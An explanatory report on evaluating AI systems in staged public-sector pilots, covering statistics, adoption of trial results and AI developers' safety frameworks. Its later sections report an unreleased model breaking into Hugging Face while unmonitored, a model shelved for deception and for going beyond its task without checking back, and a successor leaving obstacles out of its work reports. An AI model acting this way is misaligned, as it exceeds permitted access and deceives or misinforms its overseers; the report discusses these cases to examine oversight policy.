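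Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch 70 per cent of them, the upper bound on the error rate after 500 cases with no detected errors rises to about 0.85 per cent, or 8,500 wrong decisions a year. Even with perfect reviewers, one error in 500 cases raises the bound to about 0.95 per cent.

The benefits agency should not expect a stage without ordinary mistakes, since its caseworkers already get 5 per cent of claims wrong. The rule is more useful for rare and serious errors, such as a refusal that leaves a family with no income. If the AI system made such an error once in every 1,000 claims, it would harm 1,000 families a year. A stage of 500 claims would still have about a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing no such error.

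Small stages do catch terrible systems. If 5 per cent of drafts contained a serious error and reviewers caught 70 per cent of them, they would find at least one in a stage of 100 claims about 97 per cent of the time. This supports starting with 100 cases, but it doesn't justify ending the checks there.

The n in the rule has to be the number of cases in which the error could have happened. A system can miss a hard stop only when a patient should trigger one. If 5 per cent of Nolla's first 500 applicants should be turned away, the pilot tests the hard stops only 25 times, and even a system that caught all 25 could still miss up to about one in nine in the long run. A tester can add cases by submitting 3,000 invented patients in an afternoon, but real patients may describe a pregnancy or an allergy in ways the tester did not think of.

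Doctronic's original agreement had the same weakness. It covered 192 medicines in nine classes, from antihistamines to blood thinners, so 250 patients averaged little more than one per medicine. The whole list could have moved to the second phase with hardly any evidence on blood thinners. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances only after 250 prescriptions within that group. This is an improvement because a clean record would rule out error rates above 1.2 per cent for each group, not just for the list as a whole. The state also removed two medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats.

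For sampled review, the number of cases matters much more than the percentage. A 10 per cent sample of 200 prescriptions a month is 20 cases, and finding no errors in them rules out only error rates above about 14 per cent. The same percentage of the agency's claims would be more than 8,000 a month, probably far more than it needs. A better rule would set a minimum number of cases for each type of claim.

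### Why approval tests the pair

Suppose 1 per cent of Nolla's prescriptions are wrong and physicians catch 70 per cent of the mistakes. While physicians must approve each prescription, only 0.3 per cent of patients receive a wrong one, and the first 100 patients would probably all receive the right one. Once physicians stop checking, the rate more than triples to 1 per cent, although the software has not changed.

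Patients' results at this stage are therefore evidence about the physician and the AI as a pair. If the benefits agency plans to have a caseworker sign every draft permanently, it should test the caseworker and the AI together. The problem arises when somebody uses the pair's good record as a reason to remove the person.

To evaluate the AI system itself, the agency has to save each draft before anyone edits it and count the errors. Even this count will probably be too low, because a caseworker who reads a plausible draft before deciding the claim tends to agree with it. For a random share of claims, the caseworker should therefore decide before seeing the draft.

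Doctronic's physicians also had to rely on the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI failed to ask about a new side effect, the physician might not have known to ask either, and both would have agreed on the wrong answer. A clinician could find such omissions by interviewing a few dozen patients again from the beginning.

### Showing that the AI is no worse than a person

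Even a precise error rate does not settle whether to use the system, because people make errors too. The agency needs a non-inferiority comparison like the one in the Swedish mammography trial. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 2 per cent of claims (part of the 5 per cent they get wrong overall), and the agency would accept at most half a percentage point more from the AI system. With p as the human rate and d as the margin, the number of claims in each group is

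n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

n = 6.185 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 9,700

The 1.645 means that a system half a point worse than the caseworkers has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The 0.842 gives a system as accurate as the caseworkers an 80 per cent chance. Halving the margin quadruples the number of claims needed.

| Largest acceptable rise in wrongful refusals | Claims in each group |
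|---|---|
| 2.2 points | 500 |
| 1 point | 2,400 |
| 0.5 points | 9,700 |
| 0.2 points | 61,000 |

With 500 claims in each group, the agency could reliably show only that the AI system no more than doubles the rate of wrongful refusals. If it kept the half-point margin, an equally accurate system would pass only about 14 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the agency would reject a good product or, more likely, start arguing about the margin.

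The claims are easy to find, since two offices handle 10,000 a year, but harder to check. If an experienced caseworker needs half an hour to decide a claim again, rechecking 19,400 claims would occupy about six people for a year. Assigning whole offices to the system would raise the number of claims needed. With 200 rechecked claims from each office and an intra-office correlation of only 0.002, each group would need about 13,600 claims.

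Shadow mode needs far fewer claims for this purpose. The AI system and a caseworker decide the same claims, so a single set of 9,700 serves for both groups. If half of the AI's errors fall on claims that the caseworker also gets wrong, about 4,900 are enough, because only claims that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. The agency could measure the accuracy of the AI's drafts this way before any claimant received a decision based on a draft. It would still need the later stages to find out how caseworkers use the drafts.

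Careless reviewers make a bad system more likely to pass. If they catch only 70 per cent of wrongful refusals in both groups, a true excess of 0.7 points looks like 0.49 points, just inside the margin. The agency can correct for this by tightening the margin to 0.35 points, but that raises the requirement to about 13,900 claims in each group, and better reviewers may cost less than the larger trial.

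### Looking at the results more than once

A staged trial requires people to check the results repeatedly to decide whether to move to the next stage. Doctronic, for example, reports to the state every month. But each additional check increases the risk that a chance result will mislead them.

Suppose an AI system's true rate of agreement with physicians is 93 per cent, and it may advance when the measured rate reaches 95 per cent. If the state checks the rate once, after 500 cases, the system will pass by luck about 4 per cent of the time. If the state checks after every 100 cases and lets the system advance the first time it qualifies, more than a third of such systems will pass, most of them at the first check, when there is the least data.

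False alarms about harm also become more likely with each look at the data. Suppose the AI system makes no difference to errors, and the evaluators run a conventional test at the 5 per cent level at each look. One look gives them a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a difference. With five evenly spaced looks the chance is about 14 per cent, and with ten about 19 per cent.

Sequential stopping rules correct this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, so that the overall chance stays at 5 per cent. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that is extremely strict at first and close to the usual one at the end. For five looks, the two rules require these p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if the system had no effect):

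| Share of the data collected | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

The agency can use different rules for pausing the system and for expanding it early. Wrongly pausing a safe system delays it by a few weeks, whereas wrongly expanding a harmful one hurts claimants in every new office. A constant threshold like Pocock's suits a pause for harm because it makes stopping early easier. The O'Brien and Fleming rule suits early expansion because a lucky start is very unlikely to meet its strict early threshold.

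An agency can check the rate of serious errors after every case by using a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The agency sets an acceptable rate, say 0.5 per cent, and an unacceptable one, say 2 per cent. It keeps a running score of how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results than the acceptable rate does. The score starts at 1. Each serious error multiplies it by 4 (2 ÷ 0.5), and each case without one multiplies it by about 0.985 (98 ÷ 99.5).

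The agency stops the system if the score reaches 18 and clears it for the next stage if the score falls to 0.105. These limits keep the chance of stopping an acceptable system to about 5 per cent and of clearing an unacceptable one to about 10 per cent. The system would be cleared after 149 correct cases in a row. Each error adds about 91 cases to the number needed, and a third error within the first 86 cases would stop the trial.

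Utah's rule that one severe event pauses the pilot is simpler, and it is better for a few hundred acne patients. It would need to change for the benefits agency, because if one claim in 10,000 had a severe error, a million claims a year would cause about two pauses a week, and managers would soon find a way around them. At that size, the agency should investigate every severe error but pause only when the rate of severe errors passes a limit.

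### When the model changes during the trial

All these calculations hold only if the cases come from the same system. AI developers often replace their models within months, so a year-long trial may outlast several versions. Doctronic promised in its proposal to use "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols". If the model changes after the 200th patient, a trial of 250 patients with no errors includes only 50 cases from the version that moves to the next phase. Those 50 cases rule out only error rates above about 6 per cent. Freezing the model avoids this, but a year-long freeze may mean testing a product that the supplier no longer sells.

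The quickest alternative is a bridging test, drug regulators' term for a small study that lets them rely on evidence from another country. In an AI trial, the agency would run the new version in shadow mode on claims the old one had already handled, and have experts examine only the claims on which the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 10,000 claims. The experts find the old version wrong on 140, the new one wrong on 90, and either answer defensible on the other 70. The new version makes 50 fewer errors, an improvement of 0.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.3. This comparison takes 300 expert reviews instead of nearly 20,000.

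The bridging test is this efficient because it measures only the change between versions. If the evidence on the old version was poor, that uncertainty carries over to the new one. The supplier may also have trained the new model on the same claims, so the agency should use recent claims that the supplier has never seen. The test also can't show whether caseworkers will check the new drafts less carefully.

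To measure that, the agency can add the new version to the trial as another arm. It would divide incoming claims at random between caseworkers working alone, the old version and the new one, and drop the old version once it had enough data on it. Medical researchers call this a platform trial. As in a staggered rollout, the evaluators should compare each version only with claims that caseworkers decided alone in the same months. If the 28 offices split their claims equally among the arms, each arm would reach 9,700 claims in about two and a half months, soon enough to measure error rates before the next version arrives. But appeals take nine months, so the agency would often have stopped using a version before learning how its appeals went.

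For outcomes that take a long time to appear, the agency could test the service as it is updated rather than a single version. One group of offices would use the supplier's current model, updated whenever a new version passes a bridging test, and the other would use no model. Comparing the groups would show how a year of the updated service affects claimants. The result would be a reasonable guide to the following year if later updates were of the same kind, but a poor one if the supplier switched from a system that drafts letters to one that interviews claimants and decides their cases.

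The agency also needs a rule for when old evidence lapses, or an approval from three models ago will stay in force by default. One approach is to count each old case as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the old version had 500 clean cases and the new one has 100. If the old cases count in full, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.5 per cent. If they count for nothing, the bound is 3 per cent. If each counts as 0.3 of a case, the total is 250 and the bound is 1.2 per cent. The fraction is a judgement, and the supplier will want it to be high, so the agency should fix it before the update.

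A simpler rule would probably do for most agencies. After a minor update, if the system passes a bridging test, the old evidence counts in full and the system keeps its stage. After a change of underlying model, the system returns to the stage where staff approve every output for a set number of cases, even if it passes the test. A system that fails the test returns to shadow mode. All evidence lapses after a year unless renewed with fresh cases, since the claims and the caseworkers may have changed even if the model has not.

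## Moving from a pilot's result to adoption

Even after a good trial result, the benefits agency has to find the money, sign a contract, train 10,000 caseworkers and change how claims move through each office, often when the pilot team has gone back to other work. Few researchers have checked how often public bodies adopt what they have tested. One of the most thorough studies covers letters and emails, which are much easier to adopt than an AI system.

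### What 30 American cities did with their results

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that helps governments test nudges. A typical trial compared an ordinary letter about an unpaid traffic fine with a simpler one. DellaVigna and Linos had earlier reported modest average effects for a set of nudge-unit trials that included nearly all of these.

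From March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking the 67 city departments involved what they were now sending out. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used at least one of the tested versions after the trial. Conditions favoured adoption because the nudges were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. Even so, the cities adopted only 20 of the 73 nudges, or 27 per cent, although 45 per cent of the trials had found a statistically significant improvement.

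Strong evidence seemed to make little difference to adoption. Cities adopted 4 of the 16 nudges with zero or negative estimates (25 per cent), 6 of the 24 with positive but insignificant estimates (25 per cent) and 10 of the 33 with significant estimates (30 per cent), according to a policy brief by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024). These counts are small. By a rough calculation, a significant result could have lowered the adoption rate by as much as 15 percentage points or raised it by as much as 26. Adoption also rose with the size of the effect, from 17 per cent in the bottom third of trials to 38 per cent in the top third, but chance could explain that difference too.

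Whether the city already sent the message mattered much more. Cities adopted the nudge in 67 per cent of trials that changed an existing communication (14 of 21) and 12 per cent of trials that created a new one (6 of 52). The researchers had asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of nudge units, to predict the results, and on average they expected a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 55.

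The published percentages also imply how the two factors combine:

| | Significant improvement | No significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trial changed an existing message | 9 of 10 adopted | 5 of 11 adopted |
| Trial created a new message | 1 of 23 adopted | 5 of 29 adopted |

Cities seem to have paid attention to the evidence on messages they already sent, although 21 trials are too few to be sure. But they dropped 22 of the 23 new messages that had produced a significant improvement. Two of the dropped messages had raised the desired behaviour by more than 20 percentage points.

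### Why the new messages disappeared

The gap was almost the same for emails and other online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise mainly because a city has already budgeted for its existing letters but not for new ones.

Another possibility is that departments with existing messages are better run. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same gap when they compared trials within a single city. They also checked how often departments posted and updated forms online, and found that those in the study were much like their counterparts in similar cities. These checks only partly rule out the possibility, because a well-run department can share a city with a badly run one, and departments with existing messages tended to post more forms.

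Officials might also have had more faith in the nudges they kept. The researchers think this is unlikely, because a new message takes more work to set up and a city would be unlikely to do that work unless it expected good results. The gap was still about 60 points after they controlled for the policy area, the seniority of the staff and other differences.

The researchers favour organisational inertia as the explanation. A city has to decide whether to send a letter and what to write in it. If the letter already exists, the first decision is automatic, because somebody already prints and posts it every year. If the letter is new, somebody has to set up the mailing again after the trial. Cities that dropped a new message sent nothing rather than a different version, which is what we would expect if inertia were the cause.

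This is plausible, but nobody assigned new and existing messages at random, and the comparison within cities rests on only 36 trials in ten cities. Some cities may also have reasonably decided that a new message was not worth the continuing work.

The researchers also surveyed staff about 25 trials whose promising results had not led to adoption, along with 45 officials who had not taken part in the trials. Both groups said it would help most if senior decision-makers made adoption a priority. Logistical support, training, extra staff and funding came next, while reminders and stronger evidence came last. The low rating for evidence is unsurprising because the question was about nudges that had already succeeded. One official said that if managers do not expect staff to work on evaluation, "it falls off their priority list".

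DellaVigna and colleagues calculate that the cities would have improved their target outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points if they had adopted every nudge with a positive estimate. The cities actually gained 0.89 points, about a third as much, and new messages accounted for almost all of the shortfall. The calculation probably overstates the loss because it uses the best-performing version from each trial, whose result may have been partly luck, and leaves out the cost of sending the messages.

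Some of the learning also spread in other ways. In 22 per cent of cases, staff said the city had used similar wording for another purpose or run more trials of its own. Staff reported this more often after significant results, but the figures include only what they happened to mention.

### Adoption rates in other settings

DellaVigna and colleagues compare their 27 per cent with rates from other research. The figures look fairly similar, but each study counted something different.

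| Setting | What counted as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 73 nudge trials in US cities | The department used a tested version after the trial | 27% |
| 41 innovations funded by USAID | The innovation reached more than a million people | 24% |
| 1,465 Brazilian municipalities | The municipality was using a tax reminder letter at least a year later | 36% |
| 633 Chinese policy experiments | The policy went national | 54% |

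A USAID-funded innovation that reached 900,000 people would count as a failure, while a US city could count as an adopter after sending a single batch of letters. The Brazilian mayors had not run a trial. Researchers invited some of them to a session about evidence from elsewhere, and some of the municipalities may already have been sending reminder letters. In China, the central government could order a national roll-out and had often tried the policies where they were likely to look good. The table also doesn't show how many of the innovations deserved adoption, so a higher adoption rate is not necessarily better.

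The advantage of an existing routine is easier to compare across settings. In their study of the USAID-funded projects, Kremer and colleagues (2019) found that innovations delivered through an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely as those that needed a new one. Existing networks may also have been cheaper, which could explain part of the difference.

### England's telehealth programme

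The American cities mostly failed to act on good results. In England, the government did not wait for the full results of its telehealth trial, the Whole System Demonstrators.

*Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2012) reported on the telehealth part of the trial, which covered 3,230 people with diabetes, heart failure or chronic lung disease at 179 general practices. The researchers randomised whole practices. Patients in the telehealth group took readings such as weight or blood glucose at home up to five days a week, and nurses at a monitoring centre responded to worrying results.

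| Over 12 months | Telehealth | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| Patients admitted to hospital | 42.9% | 48.2% |
| Emergency admissions per patient | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The differences in deaths and in the share of patients admitted were statistically significant. Hospital care cost £188 less per patient in the telehealth group, but that difference was not significant, and it left out the cost of the telehealth service.

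The result on admissions is also less secure than it looks. Emergency admissions in the usual-care group rose just after the trial began, from 0.13 to 0.18 per patient per quarter. Without the first three months, the difference in the share of patients admitted would not have been significant. Steventon and colleagues suggest that recruitment visits may have uncovered health problems, or that patients may have become anxious when they learned they would not get the equipment. Recruiters also often knew which group a practice was in, so they may have enrolled sicker patients in one group than the other.

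On 5 December 2011, six months before this paper appeared, the government released a short summary of the findings, the Department of Health's *Whole System Demonstrator Programme* (2011). It reported a 45 per cent reduction in mortality and an 8 per cent reduction in hospital costs. The first figure matches the published paper, but the summary did not warn that the second might be due to chance. On the same day, ministers promised to provide remote monitoring devices to three million people over five years, according to the UK government's *Government boost to world leading UK life science industry*.

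The plan also included telecare, although the Department was still waiting for results. Those results, reported later in *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services*, were weak: 46.8 per cent of people with telecare went into hospital within a year, compared with 49.2 per cent of those without it, and the unadjusted difference was not significant.

Nick Goodwin of the King's Fund, a health think tank, supported telehealth but wanted the full results before the expansion. Digital Health's *DH 'must publish' WSD results* (2012) reports that he feared other areas would repeat what had happened in North Yorkshire and York. The health service there had bought 2,000 telehealth units but had put only 350 into use by June 2011, and was paying to store the rest. *The impact of telehealth on use of hospital care and mortality* (Steventon and Bardsley, 2012) notes that many local NHS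 plans elsewhere had already counted on savings from telehealth.

In March 2013, Henderson, Knapp and colleagues estimated in *Cost effectiveness of telehealth for patients with long term conditions* that telehealth cost £92,000 for each additional year of life in full health. If the health service was willing to pay £30,000 for such a year, there was only an 11 per cent chance that telehealth was worth the money. The estimate covered 965 patients who had answered questionnaires, so it may not fully reflect the difference in deaths. Assuming much cheaper equipment and a service running at full capacity, the estimated cost fell to £12,000.

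By then the government had chosen seven "pathfinder" areas, which were meant to have 100,000 patients using telehealth by the end of 2013. NHS England abandoned that plan in November. According to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, local commissioners doubted that telehealth was cost-effective after the disappointing trial results, and one had withdrawn over the cost. So the evidence on cost did influence some of the people who had to pay for telehealth.

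The evidence was only one reason for the failure. Digital Health's *3ML pathfinder project put out of misery* (2013) reports that the programme was in trouble by February 2013, a month before the cost results appeared. Some areas had lost key staff in a reorganisation of the health service. One abandoned its tender because it could not find a supplier willing to share the risk.

### Pennsylvania's ChatGPT pilot

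Pennsylvania expanded its use of AI more gradually. According to *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout* (Nihill, 2026), Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order in 2023 calling for state agencies to begin using generative AI. A year-long pilot of ChatGPT across 14 agencies ended in spring 2025. A year later, the state expanded the programme to 3,000 employees and was training another 6,500.

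The state reported that 85 per cent of employees had a positive experience and that they saved an estimated eight hours a week. Maddy Dwyer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, praised the pilot for its clear metrics. But Nihill mentions no comparison group.

Eight hours a week is about 96 minutes a day, more than three times what Copilot users reported in the British government's trial. If all 3,000 employees saved that much, the state would gain the equivalent of 600 full-time workers. A gain of that size should be visible in shorter backlogs or less overtime, so the state could check it fairly easily.

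The governor's order probably did more for the expansion than the eight-hour estimate did. It gave the project the backing from senior decision-makers that the American city officials said they needed, and before the pilot began, it had largely settled whether the state would use AI. The pilot could still help decide how to use it. Its managers looked for the least risky uses first, and one system notified food assistance applicants when a document was too blurry to read so they could send a better copy.

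This was a reasonable approach for office software that the state could withdraw. The same figures would be much weaker support for adopting a system that drafts refusals of benefits, since neither measures wrong decisions.

### What to arrange before the results arrive

Inertia can make a pilot worse than no pilot at all. In the earlier example, the benefits agency expected to gain £3.6 million by buying the AI system immediately. Pilot A had a 0.60 chance of a positive result, after which adoption was worth £6.8 million. If *a* is the chance that the agency actually adopts the system after a positive result, the value of deciding after the pilot is

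*a* × 0.60 × £6.8m = *a* × £4.08m

Running the pilot is worth more than the £3.6 million from buying the system straight away only if *a*, the probability that the agency follows through on the result, is above 0.88. If the agency followed through two times in three, the pilot would leave it about £0.9 million worse off than buying straight away, even before the cost of the pilot. The risk is smaller for an agency that would otherwise have done nothing, because it gains from any follow-through.

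The agency can improve its chances by naming an owner for the roll-out before the trial begins. The director of operations decides whether to adopt the system, but somebody else has to schedule the training and answer the managers' calls. This responsibility should belong to a post rather than a person. The American cities adopted 33 per cent of nudges when somebody who had worked on the trial was still in the department, and 19 per cent when everybody had left. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but the English pathfinders had similar trouble when they lost staff. The roll-out should also be one of the owner's annual objectives, or it will compete for time with the work that is listed there.

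Outside scrutiny can help keep managers' attention on a subject. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for the House of Commons, published *Use of AI in Government* (2025) in March of that year. Fourteen months later, it received the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) about its recommendations. The benefits agency could similarly promise to publish an account, a year after its trial, of what it did with the results, so that researchers would not need to spend a year contacting departments to find out.

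The owner will also need money. The agency settles its budget each October, so if it has set nothing aside, a roll-out could wait almost a year for funding after a good result in November. If the system's £10 million gain builds up evenly over five years, that delay would cost about £2 million. The agency should therefore reserve the cost of a roll-out in advance, and agree that the money will go to the shorter claim form if the result is bad. Managers could then admit that the AI system had failed without losing their funding. The budget should not include any savings from the system until the trial has confirmed them, or a bad result will leave a shortfall that somebody will be tempted to hide.

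A purchase option lets the agency fix the price without committing itself to buy. The trial contract would give the agency the right to equip up to 200 offices at a stated price, until a date some months after the results are due. Without the option, a supplier with no close rival could wait for a positive result and then raise the price by almost the full £6.8 million that adoption was worth to the agency. The option should cover updated versions of the software that pass the agency's tests, and let the agency buy for only some offices. Suppliers will probably charge for taking on this risk, and a small supplier may refuse. The agency can still buy elsewhere if prices fall.

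The experience of the American cities suggests that the system should also be part of an existing process. If the drafts appear on the screen where caseworkers already decide claims, and the normal training course covers how to check them, the agency will have less to set up after the trial. A separate website with its own password and a temporary support team would be easier to test, but staff would be more likely to forget it. DellaVigna and colleagues advise governments choosing what to test to consider whether they could keep it going afterwards. Following this advice too strictly would favour small changes to old routines over better ideas that need new ones. When an idea needs a new routine, the agency should decide before the trial who will run it in the following year.

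Some companies avoid the problem with software that automatically adopts the best-performing version of a web page. The agency could do the same for the wording of a reminder letter, where a mistake does little harm, but it should not do so for a system that influences whether people can pay their rent.

Inertia can also keep a bad system in use. Once AI drafts are part of the normal screen, caseworkers will keep using them unless somebody removes the feature. The telehealth trial similarly created an expectation of continued use by promising patients in the usual-care group that, whatever the results, they could have the equipment after 12 months if they were still eligible.

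The agency therefore needs an exit plan that takes effect by default. The licences should expire on a fixed date unless the director signs an extension, and that date should leave her enough time to decide after the results arrive. Until then, the agency should keep its old letter templates working and give caseworkers regular practice working without the system's drafts. It should also set aside staff to finish any half-processed claims and review refusals the system may have got wrong.

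## Tying trial results to AI safety policy

The benefits agency's exit plan covers only its own offices. Suppose its trial shows that new caseworkers approve most of the AI system's wrongful refusals. The agency can cancel its contract, but other agencies can still buy the system, and the supplier can still sell it for use without human review. Preventing this requires a change in safety policy, meaning the rules a developer, agency or government uses to decide whether, where and under what supervision people may use an AI system.

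A trial result can reliably change such a rule only if four links are in place:

- a rule that names the result and the action that follows from it;
- a body with the power to take that action;
- an independent account of the data;
- a default that applies if no evidence arrives.

A ministry could, for example, require a caseworker's approval for every AI draft until a trial rules out a rise of more than half a percentage point in wrongful refusals. A regulator would decide whether the trial had done so, using error counts from evaluators independent of the agency and the supplier. If the counts did not arrive by a fixed date, the approval requirement would stay in place.

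Most of the pilots described so far lacked at least one link between trial results and a policy decision. England's telehealth trial had independent evaluators but no rule for how to respond to a poor cost result. Utah's draft agreement with Doctronic listed what the company must measure but set no pass mark. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health comes closer because it has a pass mark and an expiry date and lets the state end the pilot.

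### What AI companies' frameworks commit them to

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that resemble progression criteria. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the approach in 2023. A company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are not ready.

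OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold before deploying it. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, adds that the company will not deploy a model if the risk left after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level.

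These conditions on release are real but loose. The governance framework defines its top tier for cyberattacks fairly concretely, as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. But deciding whether a model has reached a tier is a "holistic judgment", and the framework gives no number for an acceptable level of risk. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework allows but does not require outside experts to contribute.

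Some judgement is unavoidable, because a test of hacking skill is only a rough guide to what criminals would do with the model. But the people who judge whether the evidence is good enough are also responsible for the company's revenue. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar structure. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company may make it generally available only after an internal governance body accepts the written argument that it is safe.

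OpenAI has a stricter default for missing evidence: it reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It describes this as past practice, not a promise, but it did the same in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

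Around the same time, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Any rule that applies safeguards only above a threshold of ability can leave a model without the safeguards it needs if the company underestimates what the model can do.

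The two events led OpenAI to slow its own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models the company meant to deploy. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behave as intended. For models above a certain capability, it began to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, which by its estimate adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of that work.

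On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two days later, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This was consistent with the framework, because a Critical rating triggers safeguards rather than a ban. But OpenAI itself decided whether the safeguards were strong enough.

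Voluntary rules also let companies respond differently to similar risks. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Earlier that year, Anthropic had dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, TIME reported.

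Companies can also rewrite a framework while it is constraining them. In the post that described the pause, OpenAI also announced that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the governance framework, it must publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, which at least lets critics compare versions. The company also sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. But the framework does not specify how OpenAI will weigh those scores against other evidence, or how much remaining risk it will accept.

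### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) attributes the concerns to researchers who tested the model inside the company.

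The company cancelled its launch after a bad safety test result, even though it had a launch date and a strong commercial reason to keep it. This is good evidence that a safety test can be decisive. Few of the government pilots in earlier sections stopped anything so close to completion.

It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's published rules work. The governance framework's tiers mostly describe a model's capabilities, whereas the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behavior. The framework does cover loss of control, which includes deception, but OpenAI calls most of that part "exploratory" and sets no rate of deception at which it must withhold a model. Different managers could probably have released the same model without breaching any published threshold.

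Outsiders could see that the launch did not happen in October, but they could not verify the test result behind the decision, because OpenAI chose the tests, ran them, set the pass threshold and announced the outcome. Independent researchers could not repeat the tests because they could not buy access to an unreleased model. There is no sign that the company had another motive, such as high running costs, but outsiders could not rule one out.

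OpenAI publishes its safety assessments in a "system card" when it launches a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on outside alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an evaluation group. A model that fails before launch may never get a card, so the public tends to learn more about models that pass than about models that fail, although a failure would show much more clearly what standard a model must meet.

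OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published 12 days before the decision, is a partial remedy. It commits the company to disclosing cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and came with six reports, but the company is still reporting on its own models.

A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Because this comparison is with the previous released model, it does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, or by how much.

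An outside test of the same model left a much clearer record. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With an outer layer of filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release.

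The gap was in a second line of defence, since versions with the full protections had refused all along, and SecureBio had no power to delay the launch. But anyone can trace how the finding led to the fix, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI has proposed more formal rules. On the day it shelved the model, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a full argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The company calls this standard "aspirational" for now. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, internal use, and public release. These already resemble a staged trial, and each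 would be a natural place for a published pass mark.

### What law and agreement now provide

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

California's law makes a company's promise enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. If OpenAI wrote that it would withhold any model that deceived users in more than 1 per cent of test cases, the state could penalise it for breaking that rule. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise only to make a holistic judgement. The law may therefore encourage vague frameworks, although companies must publish them, so outsiders can at least see how vague they are.

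New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

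The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

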